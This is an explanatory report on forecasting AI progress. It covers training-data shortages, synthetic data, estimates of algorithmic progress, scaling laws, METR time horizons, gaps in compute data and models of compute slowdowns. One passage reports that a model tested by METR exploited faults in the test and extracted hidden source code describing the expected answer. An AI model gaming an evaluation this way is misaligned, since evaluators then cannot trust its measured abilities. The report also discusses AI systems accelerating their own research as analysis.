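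The value of pictures as training data depends on whether they make a model better at the things people want from it. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Aghajanyan and others in which text and other media reinforced each other when a model trained on an even mix. That is encouraging, but the *International AI Safety Report* cautions that a video frame carries less meaning than a paragraph and that developers need new techniques to learn much from video. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that models still did worse on questions about images than on harder questions in text. Developers will train on more pictures and sound because customers want models that can see and speak, but it is unclear how far this will make up for a shortage of text.

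### Text written by models

Models can easily produce enough text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly generated 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. But a model trained on another model's output may learn little that is new. Villalobos and colleagues describe experiments in which repeatedly training models on model-written text gave increasingly uniform and unrealistic results. Mixing in human writing reduces this problem.

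Some researchers keep synthetic text close to a human original. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) trains a generator to write new versions of existing documents and rewards it for versions that are still useful to the model being trained. This can get more out of the same documents but does not add facts missing from them.

In a 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated how much compute it would take to generate better synthetic text. Its earlier work had found that when a model reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute for each answer, its output can match that of a model trained with ten times the compute. A developer could train the next, larger model on those answers. Generating them would take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. With compute growing fourfold a year, this would delay a developer by six months.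 Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative, and at the time nobody had shown that the method worked for pre-training a leading model.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check whether an answer is right. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. A developer can run the model's program against tests or compare its mathematical result with the known answer, so people must supply the problems but not worked solutions.

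This method can turn a small amount of human data into far more training data. Epoch AI's 2025 study cites an estimate that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released that January, started its reasoning training with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and produced trillions of tokens of training data from them. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, had earlier mastered chess and Go entirely by playing against itself. Such training can use a lot of compute. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used about a hundred times more compute to simulate games than to train the model.

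There is less reason for confidence when answers are hard to check. Developers can use a second model to judge an essay or a business plan, but if its judgments are sometimes wrong, generating more attempts eventually stops helping. The *International AI Safety Report* describes training separate "verifier" models for such work as still largely theoretical. Another concern is that reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. Epoch AI cites early evidence for this from Yue and others (2025), who compared reinforcement learning with distillation, in which a model learns from the output of a stronger one. If they are right, checkable tasks can't fully replace new text.

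### Whether a shortage has slowed the leading models

The evidence that a shortage has already slowed the leading models is weak. GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when OpenAI released it in February 2025, and GPT-5 then broke with the practice of making each generation much larger. According to Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the old trend would have required 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5's pre-training. By the Chinchilla rule, that much compute calls for about 58 trillion tokens, which is nearly four times the largest dataset known in 2024 but well within Epoch AI's estimate of the stock. Good text may have become harder to find by then, but Epoch AI attributes the change to post-training having become a better use of compute, which would explain it without a shortage.

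Developers of leading models often keep the size of their datasets secret, so outsiders have to judge from results. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), lists recent achievements of AI systems, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with machine-checked proofs, and the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Most items on the list are in mathematics and software, where computers can check much of the work. This is consistent with checkable tasks having replaced web text as the main source of improvement, though developers also concentrate on software because customers pay for it. Genewein and colleagues think that models may overcome a shortage of good data "relatively smoothly" by learning from their own interactions with simulations and the real world.

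*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that data, not compute, is the true limit in the long run. It points to shortages in medicine, mathematics, high-quality code and languages other than English. A worldwide total of data can hide these shortages. A developer with plenty of English web pages may still have too few medical records to train a model for hospitals.

### Permission to use it

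Much of the text in these estimates is copyrighted. In June 2025, a federal judge in California ruled in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, which American copyright law allows without permission, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. That is less than a sixth of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The ruling does not bind other courts, and a contrary ruling could make training data much more expensive.

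Many owners of text would rather sell it than let AI companies use it for free. PBS's *AI gold rush for chatbot training data could run out* described companies signing deals for text from Reddit and news organisations, and OpenAI has licences from Stack Overflow, *The Atlantic*, *Time* and Vox Media. Epoch AI expected copyright to have little effect on the total volume of text but more on books and reputable journalism, whose owners can afford to sue. Websites can also block AI crawlers. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, began doing this by default on new sites while testing a system that lets owners charge for access.

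Private text is harder to buy. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding both to a high estimate of the indexed web would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand grows quickly. Using private messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and rival companies control the different collections. Where the law forbids such use, developers could not buy the text at any price unless legislators changed the law.

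For other text, the cost of paying people to write more sets a rough upper limit on the price. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that 10 million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. They considered this uneconomical for general training, but the amount is comparable to what Epoch AI expects the hardware for one of the largest training runs of 2030 to cost, about $200 billion. Only the few developers that could afford such a run would be likely to afford text at that price.

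## How fast algorithms improve, and whether that depends on compute

Developers who can't get more chips or text can still find better ways to use what they have. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it as the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Suppose one method needs 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score and a later method needs 10^23. The later method is ten times as efficient, so a developer who uses 10^24 FLOP with it should get the performance that the earlier method would have needed 10^25 FLOP to reach. The run's effective compute is then 10^25 FLOP. This calculation assumes that the tenfold advantage is the same at every scale, which may not be true.

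### A fixed target

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this measure to image recognition. They trained networks from scratch and counted the operations each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 network whose first five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the pictures in a standard test. EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, because it took 22 times fewer passes through the training pictures and half as much arithmetic per pass. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months, which is growth of about 1.7 times a year. Ajeya Cotra later used this work in her forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, but assumed a slower rate of improvement.

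The measured gain depends partly on when AlexNet's developers happened to stop training. The network had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. The choice of accuracy target can matter far more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to label 60% of pictures correctly halved every 7.7 months, or about threefold a year, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months, or about 250,000-fold a year. The difference is presumably because few networks had yet reached the higher target.

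### From threefold to sixtyfold a year

For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoided relying on a single target. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and text both become more productive each year:

L = A/(N × e^(gt))^a + B/(D × e^(ht))^b

Here t is the number of years since a base year, and g and h are the rates at which models get better at using parameters and text. Compute is proportional to N × D, so compute efficiency grows at the rate g + h. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), an efficiency gain of a little under threefold a year. This compounds to about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, although Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain that large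 in their data.

Their estimate covers only pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores, which also reflect some of the gains from post-training. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

The constant k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes from the same family gives an estimate of k, because these models share a training recipe. Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data, and their k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

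This result is fragile because the calculation divides by k. When k is small, meaning extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress is fourfold a year using Llama 2 alone and twentyfold using Llama 3.1. With statistical error included, the range runs from no progress to fiftyfold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how quickly the compute others need to repeat an achievement falls. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used an index that averages ten tests. For each of a series of score levels, he fitted a line through the models that successively set a record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The median line showed compute falling 16-fold a year, and his weighted average was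 57-fold, which he rounds to 60. In his main analysis, the individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold a year.

Followers have two advantages over the first developer: they know that the result is possible, and they can train on the leading model's output. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who worked on the sixfold estimate, objected that the wide spread of Scher's results made the method unreliable. He also pointed out that newer models may have had more training aimed at the tests, and that reasoning models save training compute partly by using more compute for each answer. But he agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up. For the following year, Scher forecast a twentyfold fall in the compute needed to match one recent model, and Shah forecast a fall of about thirteenfold.

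Over five years, threefold annual progress compounds to a 243-fold gain, and sixfold to a 7,776-fold gain. Epoch AI expects physical compute to grow about a thousandfold between 2025 and 2030, so better algorithms would add less than larger training runs at the threefold rate and nearly eight times as much at the sixfold rate. Scher's rates don't belong in this comparison because they describe how quickly the compute others need to repeat a result falls, which is weak evidence of how far the leading developers advance.

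Other estimates offer only weak support for a rate near threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, lists three with halving times of six to eight months, but only one of them, the 2024 study, measures training efficiency. The others are a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the falling price of running models. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter essay by a co-author of the 2024 study, now gives a guess of tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. Compounded over five years, that interval runs from 32-fold to about 300 million-fold.

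### When good algorithms and large runs go together

Most of these estimates come from models that companies chose to build, and a company may decide how much compute to use after seeing how good its algorithms are. The 2024 study assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out what happens if they don't. The estimated rate of progress is a ratio:

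rate = yearly improvement with resources held fixed ÷ improvement from extra resources

If the developers with the best algorithms also carry out the largest training runs, their models do well for both reasons. A researcher who can see only the size of the runs attributes all of their performance to size. The researcher therefore overestimates the effect of extra resources, which makes the denominator too large and the estimate of algorithmic progress too low.

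If better algorithms instead tend to go with smaller training runs, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too high. For example, a company with better methods might lead the market with a modest run while its rivals use larger runs to make up for weaker methods. Larger runs would then appear to help less than they do, and too much of the progress would be attributed to algorithms. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and dataset size produced an estimate of 16.5%, while a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The size of the error depends on how much algorithms are assumed to differ between developers.

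Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent of about 0.37 for training data, whereas the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The growth rate is calculated by dividing by this exponent, so if the experiments are right, the published rate is about nine times too high. Applying the same correction to compute as a whole would reduce the annual gain from threefold to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13-fold, and the five-year gain from 243-fold to less than twofold. Whitfill treats the ninefold figure only as a first estimate because the studies differ in many other ways, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

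Comparing models within one family, as the 2025 study did to find k, removes much of this problem, but the estimate then depends on 12 Llama models. Experiments that vary algorithms and compute separately would be better evidence, and they can also test whether an algorithmic gain is the same at every scale.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the 22,000-fold gain from individual inventions. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time to measure how much extra compute each reversal required. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. All the changes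 together reduced the compute needed 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. The total was still below a hundredfold after they included published estimates for better data and other changes they had not tested.

The rest of the gain might appear only in larger models. When Gundlach and colleagues trained both types of network at several sizes, the transformer's advantage rose from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. This happens when the loss that training can still remove falls faster with compute for one design than for the other. If it falls in proportion to C^(−p) for the LSTM and C^(−q) for the transformer, with q larger than p, the compute saving f grows with the size of the run:

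f ∝ C^(1 − p/q)

The study extrapolates its results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, its figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduces the compute needed by a factor of 352, and moving to the Chinchilla balance between parameters and text reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. Both gains grow with scale. All other changes together contribute a factor of 2.6. The combined reduction is about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

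On this account, much of the progress that seems to come from a steady flow of inventions is due to growth in compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the efficiency of modern transformers relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year even if nobody invents anything. Their efficiency relative to an ordinary transformer does not rise. If training compute grew only 1.8-fold a year, as chip sales might if spending had to keep pace with cash flow, the same relationship would imply a rise of about 23% a year relative to LSTMs.

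Whether algorithmic progress depends on compute matters for forecasts that multiply the trends together. Genewein and colleagues combine yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper chips, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. They attribute the algorithmic gains largely to many small improvements. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of that threefold gain comes from growth in compute, so a chip shortage would slow the growth of effective compute both directly and by slowing algorithmic progress.

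However, the experiments were very small. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP according to the Epoch AI essay, so the 2023 figure involves extrapolating more than 100,000-fold in compute. Better tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. If the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller, the two large changes still account for most of the gain, but the total gain is sensitive to that difference. The study also stops at 2023, before reasoning models.

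More recent gains don't seem to need ever larger training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3, its 2020 model, but does much better on MMLU. Epoch AI's essay calculates a gain of two- to fivefold a year from this comparison, which growth in training compute can't explain. It suggests that most recent progress comes from better data, including text that developers have filtered carefully or generated for particular tasks.

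Better data can still depend on the compute used to train another model. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capability of the larger model BERT and took 3% of the compute to train, but only because BERT already existed. Researchers usually count only the smaller model's training run, so distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency. If OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b on a larger model's output, the comparison with GPT-3 also leaves out the larger model's compute. A limit on hardware would then do little to stop followers from catching up, but could still slow the developer that has to train the first capable model.

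Developers may also need compute to discover improvements. Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has described many changes that look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Other changes can help only large models. Training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason would probably not have worked, so a laboratory limited to small models might have dropped the idea. OpenAI's research compute budget rose even as its final training run for GPT-5 shrank, which fits this account but does not show how much OpenAI could have discovered with less compute.

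### If AI systems do the research

Hardware limits would constrain AI progress much less if AI systems could find better algorithms without more chips. More efficient algorithms would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, which could then improve the algorithms further. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that if this loop can accelerate by itself, hardware limits would not affect whether AI gets very powerful very quickly.

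Whether algorithmic progress accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort ever spent on algorithms multiplies their efficiency by 2^r. If r is 1, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can do twice as much research. The next doubling of total effort needs twice as much work, so it takes as long as the last one. Successive doublings take less time if r is above 1 and more time if r is below 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

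Faster algorithmic progress in the past would imply a higher r. Some estimates of r assume threefold progress, and assuming tenfold instead makes an explosion look more likely. But if growth in training compute produced part of that progress, those estimates attribute too much of it to researchers, and r is lower. The Epoch AI essay concludes that the two points together make an explosion less likely, though it still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Better data might get around the limit, for example if AI systems could build better practice tasks for training.

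The historical record shows at most one recent acceleration. The 2024 study found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up in pre-training algorithms. Using data up to late 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of leading models had grown about twice as fast since April 2024 as before. However, in simulations with no acceleration, their test still reported one 38% of the time on average. The estimated turning point came several months before the rise of reasoning models, which Ho and colleagues think probably explain why progress in the year after September 2024 slightly exceeded the earlier trend. Even if the acceleration is real, a single increase in the rate of progress is different from a feedback loop, in which the rate would keep rising.

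In 2026, Genewein and colleagues wrote that the automation of AI research "has only just begun". They expect shortages and other frictions to eventually slow any feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development, but do not know when. Faster progress alone would not show that AI systems can speed up research without more hardware, because developers are also buying more compute for training and experiments. The evidence would be clearer if a laboratory's algorithms improved faster and faster while the compute it used for research and training stayed the same.

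## How well inputs predict what AI systems can do

Forecasters who extrapolate effective compute assume that more of it produces more capable systems. For that to be true, extra compute has to reduce a model's error in training, lower error has to raise its scores on tests, and higher scores have to mean it can do more useful work. Each step is less predictable than the one before.

### From compute to error

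Developers can predict training error unusually well. Under the Chinchilla scaling law with refitted constants, the error that training can still remove is proportional to C^(−0.18), where C is compute, if compute is split optimally between parameters and text. Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of that remaining error. The law correctly implied that Chinchilla would beat Gopher, although both were far larger than any model used to fit it. Sarma and colleagues count this regularity among the few inputs to AI forecasts with real predictive value.

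### From error to test scores

People use models to perform tasks, and the scaling law doesn't predict how much a given reduction in training loss will improve performance on them. The refitted formula gives Chinchilla a loss of about 1.98 and Gopher about 2.00, a difference of just over 1%. Chinchilla scored almost eight percentage points higher than Gopher on MMLU. On another test, the same difference in loss might have had no effect or a much larger one.

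A single test also tracks progress poorly over several years, because weak models can only guess and strong ones get nearly everything right. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the top of leading tests within two years of the tests' release. Researchers have built two measures that cover a longer period.

METR, a non-profit research organisation, measures what AI systems can do by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For example, a person takes three seconds to choose which of four files is a shell script, 56 minutes to write a program that converts data from one format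 to another, and eight hours to make a tool for testing trading strategies run much faster.

METR first pays skilled people to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The 2025 study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. An AI system then attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

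probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are constants fitted for each system. When t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. β measures how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A system with a 50% horizon of an hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes would have a 20% chance of completing a five-hour task.

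A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and AI systems usually finish several times faster when they succeed. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third, according to METR's page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

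In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. These are some of the results, before METR corrected a fitting mistake that March:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon, in minutes | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
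| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The 2025 study found that the horizon of leading systems had doubled every 207 days since 2019, a 3.4-fold increase each year. On the enlarged task set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Doubling every 89 days would multiply the horizon by 17 in a year. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, because the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set.

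When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires plenty of tasks that the system often fails. METR had few such tasks left. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. When a system's time horizon is longer than most of the tasks, a few results can change the estimate substantially.

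Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June, the horizon it measured depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited faults in the test. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal, relying on reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase a year.

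Equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that for tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, how long a task takes humans barely predicts how hard it is for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Their estimate of each system's overall ability almost coincides with METR's curve after rescaling, so the curve is still a good record of progress on these tasks. But difficulty may not keep rising with human time in the same way on tasks longer than those in the set.

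Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests and does not need human times. It grew out of the study by Ho and colleagues that pooled 38 tests, and it uses a similar curve:

score of a model on a test = σ(a × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A program chooses all these values together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if a third model has taken a test in common with each of them. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the resulting number is harder to interpret than a length of time.

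Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at about 126 on this scale, GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-6 Astra at 167, and finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's rate. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR measured.

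Neither measure uses training compute, so researchers can check how closely ability tracks compute. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models' time horizons on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other test scores.

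Whitfill and colleagues found that a single slope relating the logarithm of compute to the logarithm of the horizon explained 91% of the variation within each model family and test. They then used the Chinchilla formula to replace each model's compute with the smallest amount that would reach the same training error, and the share rose to 95%. This second analysis effectively tests the link from error to ability. They estimate that ten times the compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long if algorithms stay the same.

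The fit is close across four orders of magnitude, though the curve flattens somewhat for the largest models. The calculation also gives each model family and test its own starting level, so it can predict how much a family will gain from extra compute, but not how good a new family will be.

### Ability without a larger training run

Ability is less closely tied to training compute when comparing models from different developers and years. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown fairly steadily, yet METR's time horizons have doubled about twice as fast since 2024 as over the whole period since 2019. Ho and colleagues found a similar but less certain acceleration in Epoch AI's measure.

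The faster trend came with reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through each problem at length before answering. In the 2025 METR study, o3 was significantly above the long-run trend. Much of o3's extra computation happens after training, when it answers questions, so a count of training FLOP doesn't include it.

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a forecaster who ranked the two by training compute would have wrongly expected GPT-4.5 to be more capable. OpenAI's total research compute did rise and may be the better predictor, but it covers the company's research over a year and can't be matched to one model.

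### From scores to useful work

Companies have begun to publish how often AI agents succeed at their employees' actual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

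METR's curve can be fitted roughly to these figures by treating each range as a single task length. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are crude because there are only two task lengths for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data.

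If GPT-6 Astra's working week is a 50% time horizon, METR's usual measure, it is about 18 times longer than the October figure for OpenAI. Much of this gap may arise because the people METR times are new to the code they work on. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it, and that AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a constant 18-fold gap would mean a delay of about 15 months.

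Naam argues that the gap is larger and growing. He calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while Epoch AI's index would imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Both sides of the comparison are estimates, since he adjusts OpenAI's success rates for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools and converts index points into hours. But his claim that the 80% horizon has grown slowly fits the rough calculation above. The claim matters for any job where checking and repairing failed work takes nearly as much effort as doing it.

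Performance on tasks that can't be graded automatically is even harder to predict from test scores. METR's November update included some of these tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kwa and colleagues had earlier found that models succeeded less often on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, though success rates on both improved at a similar pace. Time horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and METR expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

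### Seven systems out of 62

To estimate how ability depends on compute among leading systems, researchers need measures of both for the same systems. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as a forecast of AI milestones but became an audit of the data. Its sample runs to 12 August 2026 and contains 62 systems. Developers have released the weights (the trained parameters) of 35 and kept the other 27 closed.

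In his data, all 35 open-weight systems have a compute estimate, but none has a METR time horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 have a time horizon, only eight have a compute estimate, and seven have both. No closed system released in 2026 has a compute estimate.

A forecaster could fit a line through seven points, but seven are too few to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, better data or longer reasoning over the same years. Compute figures are also missing mostly for recent closed models, rather than at random, so the line would describe an earlier period and might no longer apply.

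Costa also found that 52 of the 71 substantive results (73.2%) came from METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme. These 52 appear to be the 50% and 80% horizons of the same 26 systems, and counting each system once would reduce METR's share to 58%. Errors in the programme's tasks or human completion times could affect all 52 results in the same direction, so they are not 52 independent confirmations. Nobody can estimate the size of such errors without an overlapping programme.

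Revising a test can also distort the trend. For seven systems measured on both the old and the new METR tasks, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so a forecaster who joins the two series could mistake the change of scale for faster progress. A comparison of seven systems can reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 systems.

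Costa's paper is a preprint by a single author, and he chose the sample himself. METR's log lists horizons for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so a wider search would probably find more than seven matches, but it would not recover the compute figures that developers have since kept secret. Costa does not conclude that forecasting is impossible. Extrapolating METR's horizon by release date doesn't require compute figures, but it can't show what would happen if compute grew more slowly.

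### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues filled this gap with theory. Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on effective compute, written here as training compute C times algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

In the second, algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−p) × E^q

The exponent p allows for ideas getting harder to find as algorithms improve, and q measures the returns to experiments. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency grows at a rate proportional to E^q/A^p. That rate can stay constant only if A^p grows as fast as E^q, so in the long run A grows q/p times as fast as E. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, and each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by a fixed percentage, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving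 compute growth halves horizon growth.

For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, reported by The Information in 2025. In these projections, growth continues at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. They assumed that growth would stay at the 2029–2030 rate afterwards and that computation per dollar would keep increasing at its past rate. Under these assumptions, AI systems reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend had continued. At 80% success, the delay is seven years.

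More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed. Diminishing returns would lengthen the delays further. If the flattening among the largest Llama and Qwen models is real, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

The historical record alone can't confirm the model, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will look proportional, whether or not one causes the other. The independent evidence is the comparison within two model families, which Whitfill and colleagues do not consider decisive.

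The model also assumes that compute is the only limit on research. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45%. But the model rules out AI systems speeding up research without more hardware, and some evidence now suggests they can. In November 2026, METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's work. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast that year on certain tasks, and that the use of AI in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration.

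Outsiders can't check this easily. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. If they are right, the model's assumption is more likely to hold than METR's estimate implies.

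The model's dates now look too late because it started from a horizon that doubled every seven months. A one-month horizon, which METR counts as 167 working hours, is only about two doublings beyond a working week. At the rate reported in November 2026, AI systems would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins. Slower compute growth would then mainly delay longer tasks and more reliable performance.

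## Turning compute growth into arrival dates

To estimate when AGI will arrive, a forecaster needs both a growth rate and a threshold, such as the compute that would be enough to train AGI or the time horizon it would need. Researchers can measure growth every year, but nobody has observed the threshold, so forecasters have to estimate it. They first based their estimates on the human brain and have more recently used tests of existing AI systems.

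### Computers as fast as a brain

The earliest of these forecasts predicted human-level AI for the year when a computer could match the brain's operations per second. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that this would happen in 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the source for these dates, describes this record as surprisingly good. That seems generous to Moravec, whose first date has passed and whose second is 30 years later. Nobody can judge the other two predictions until the end of the decade.

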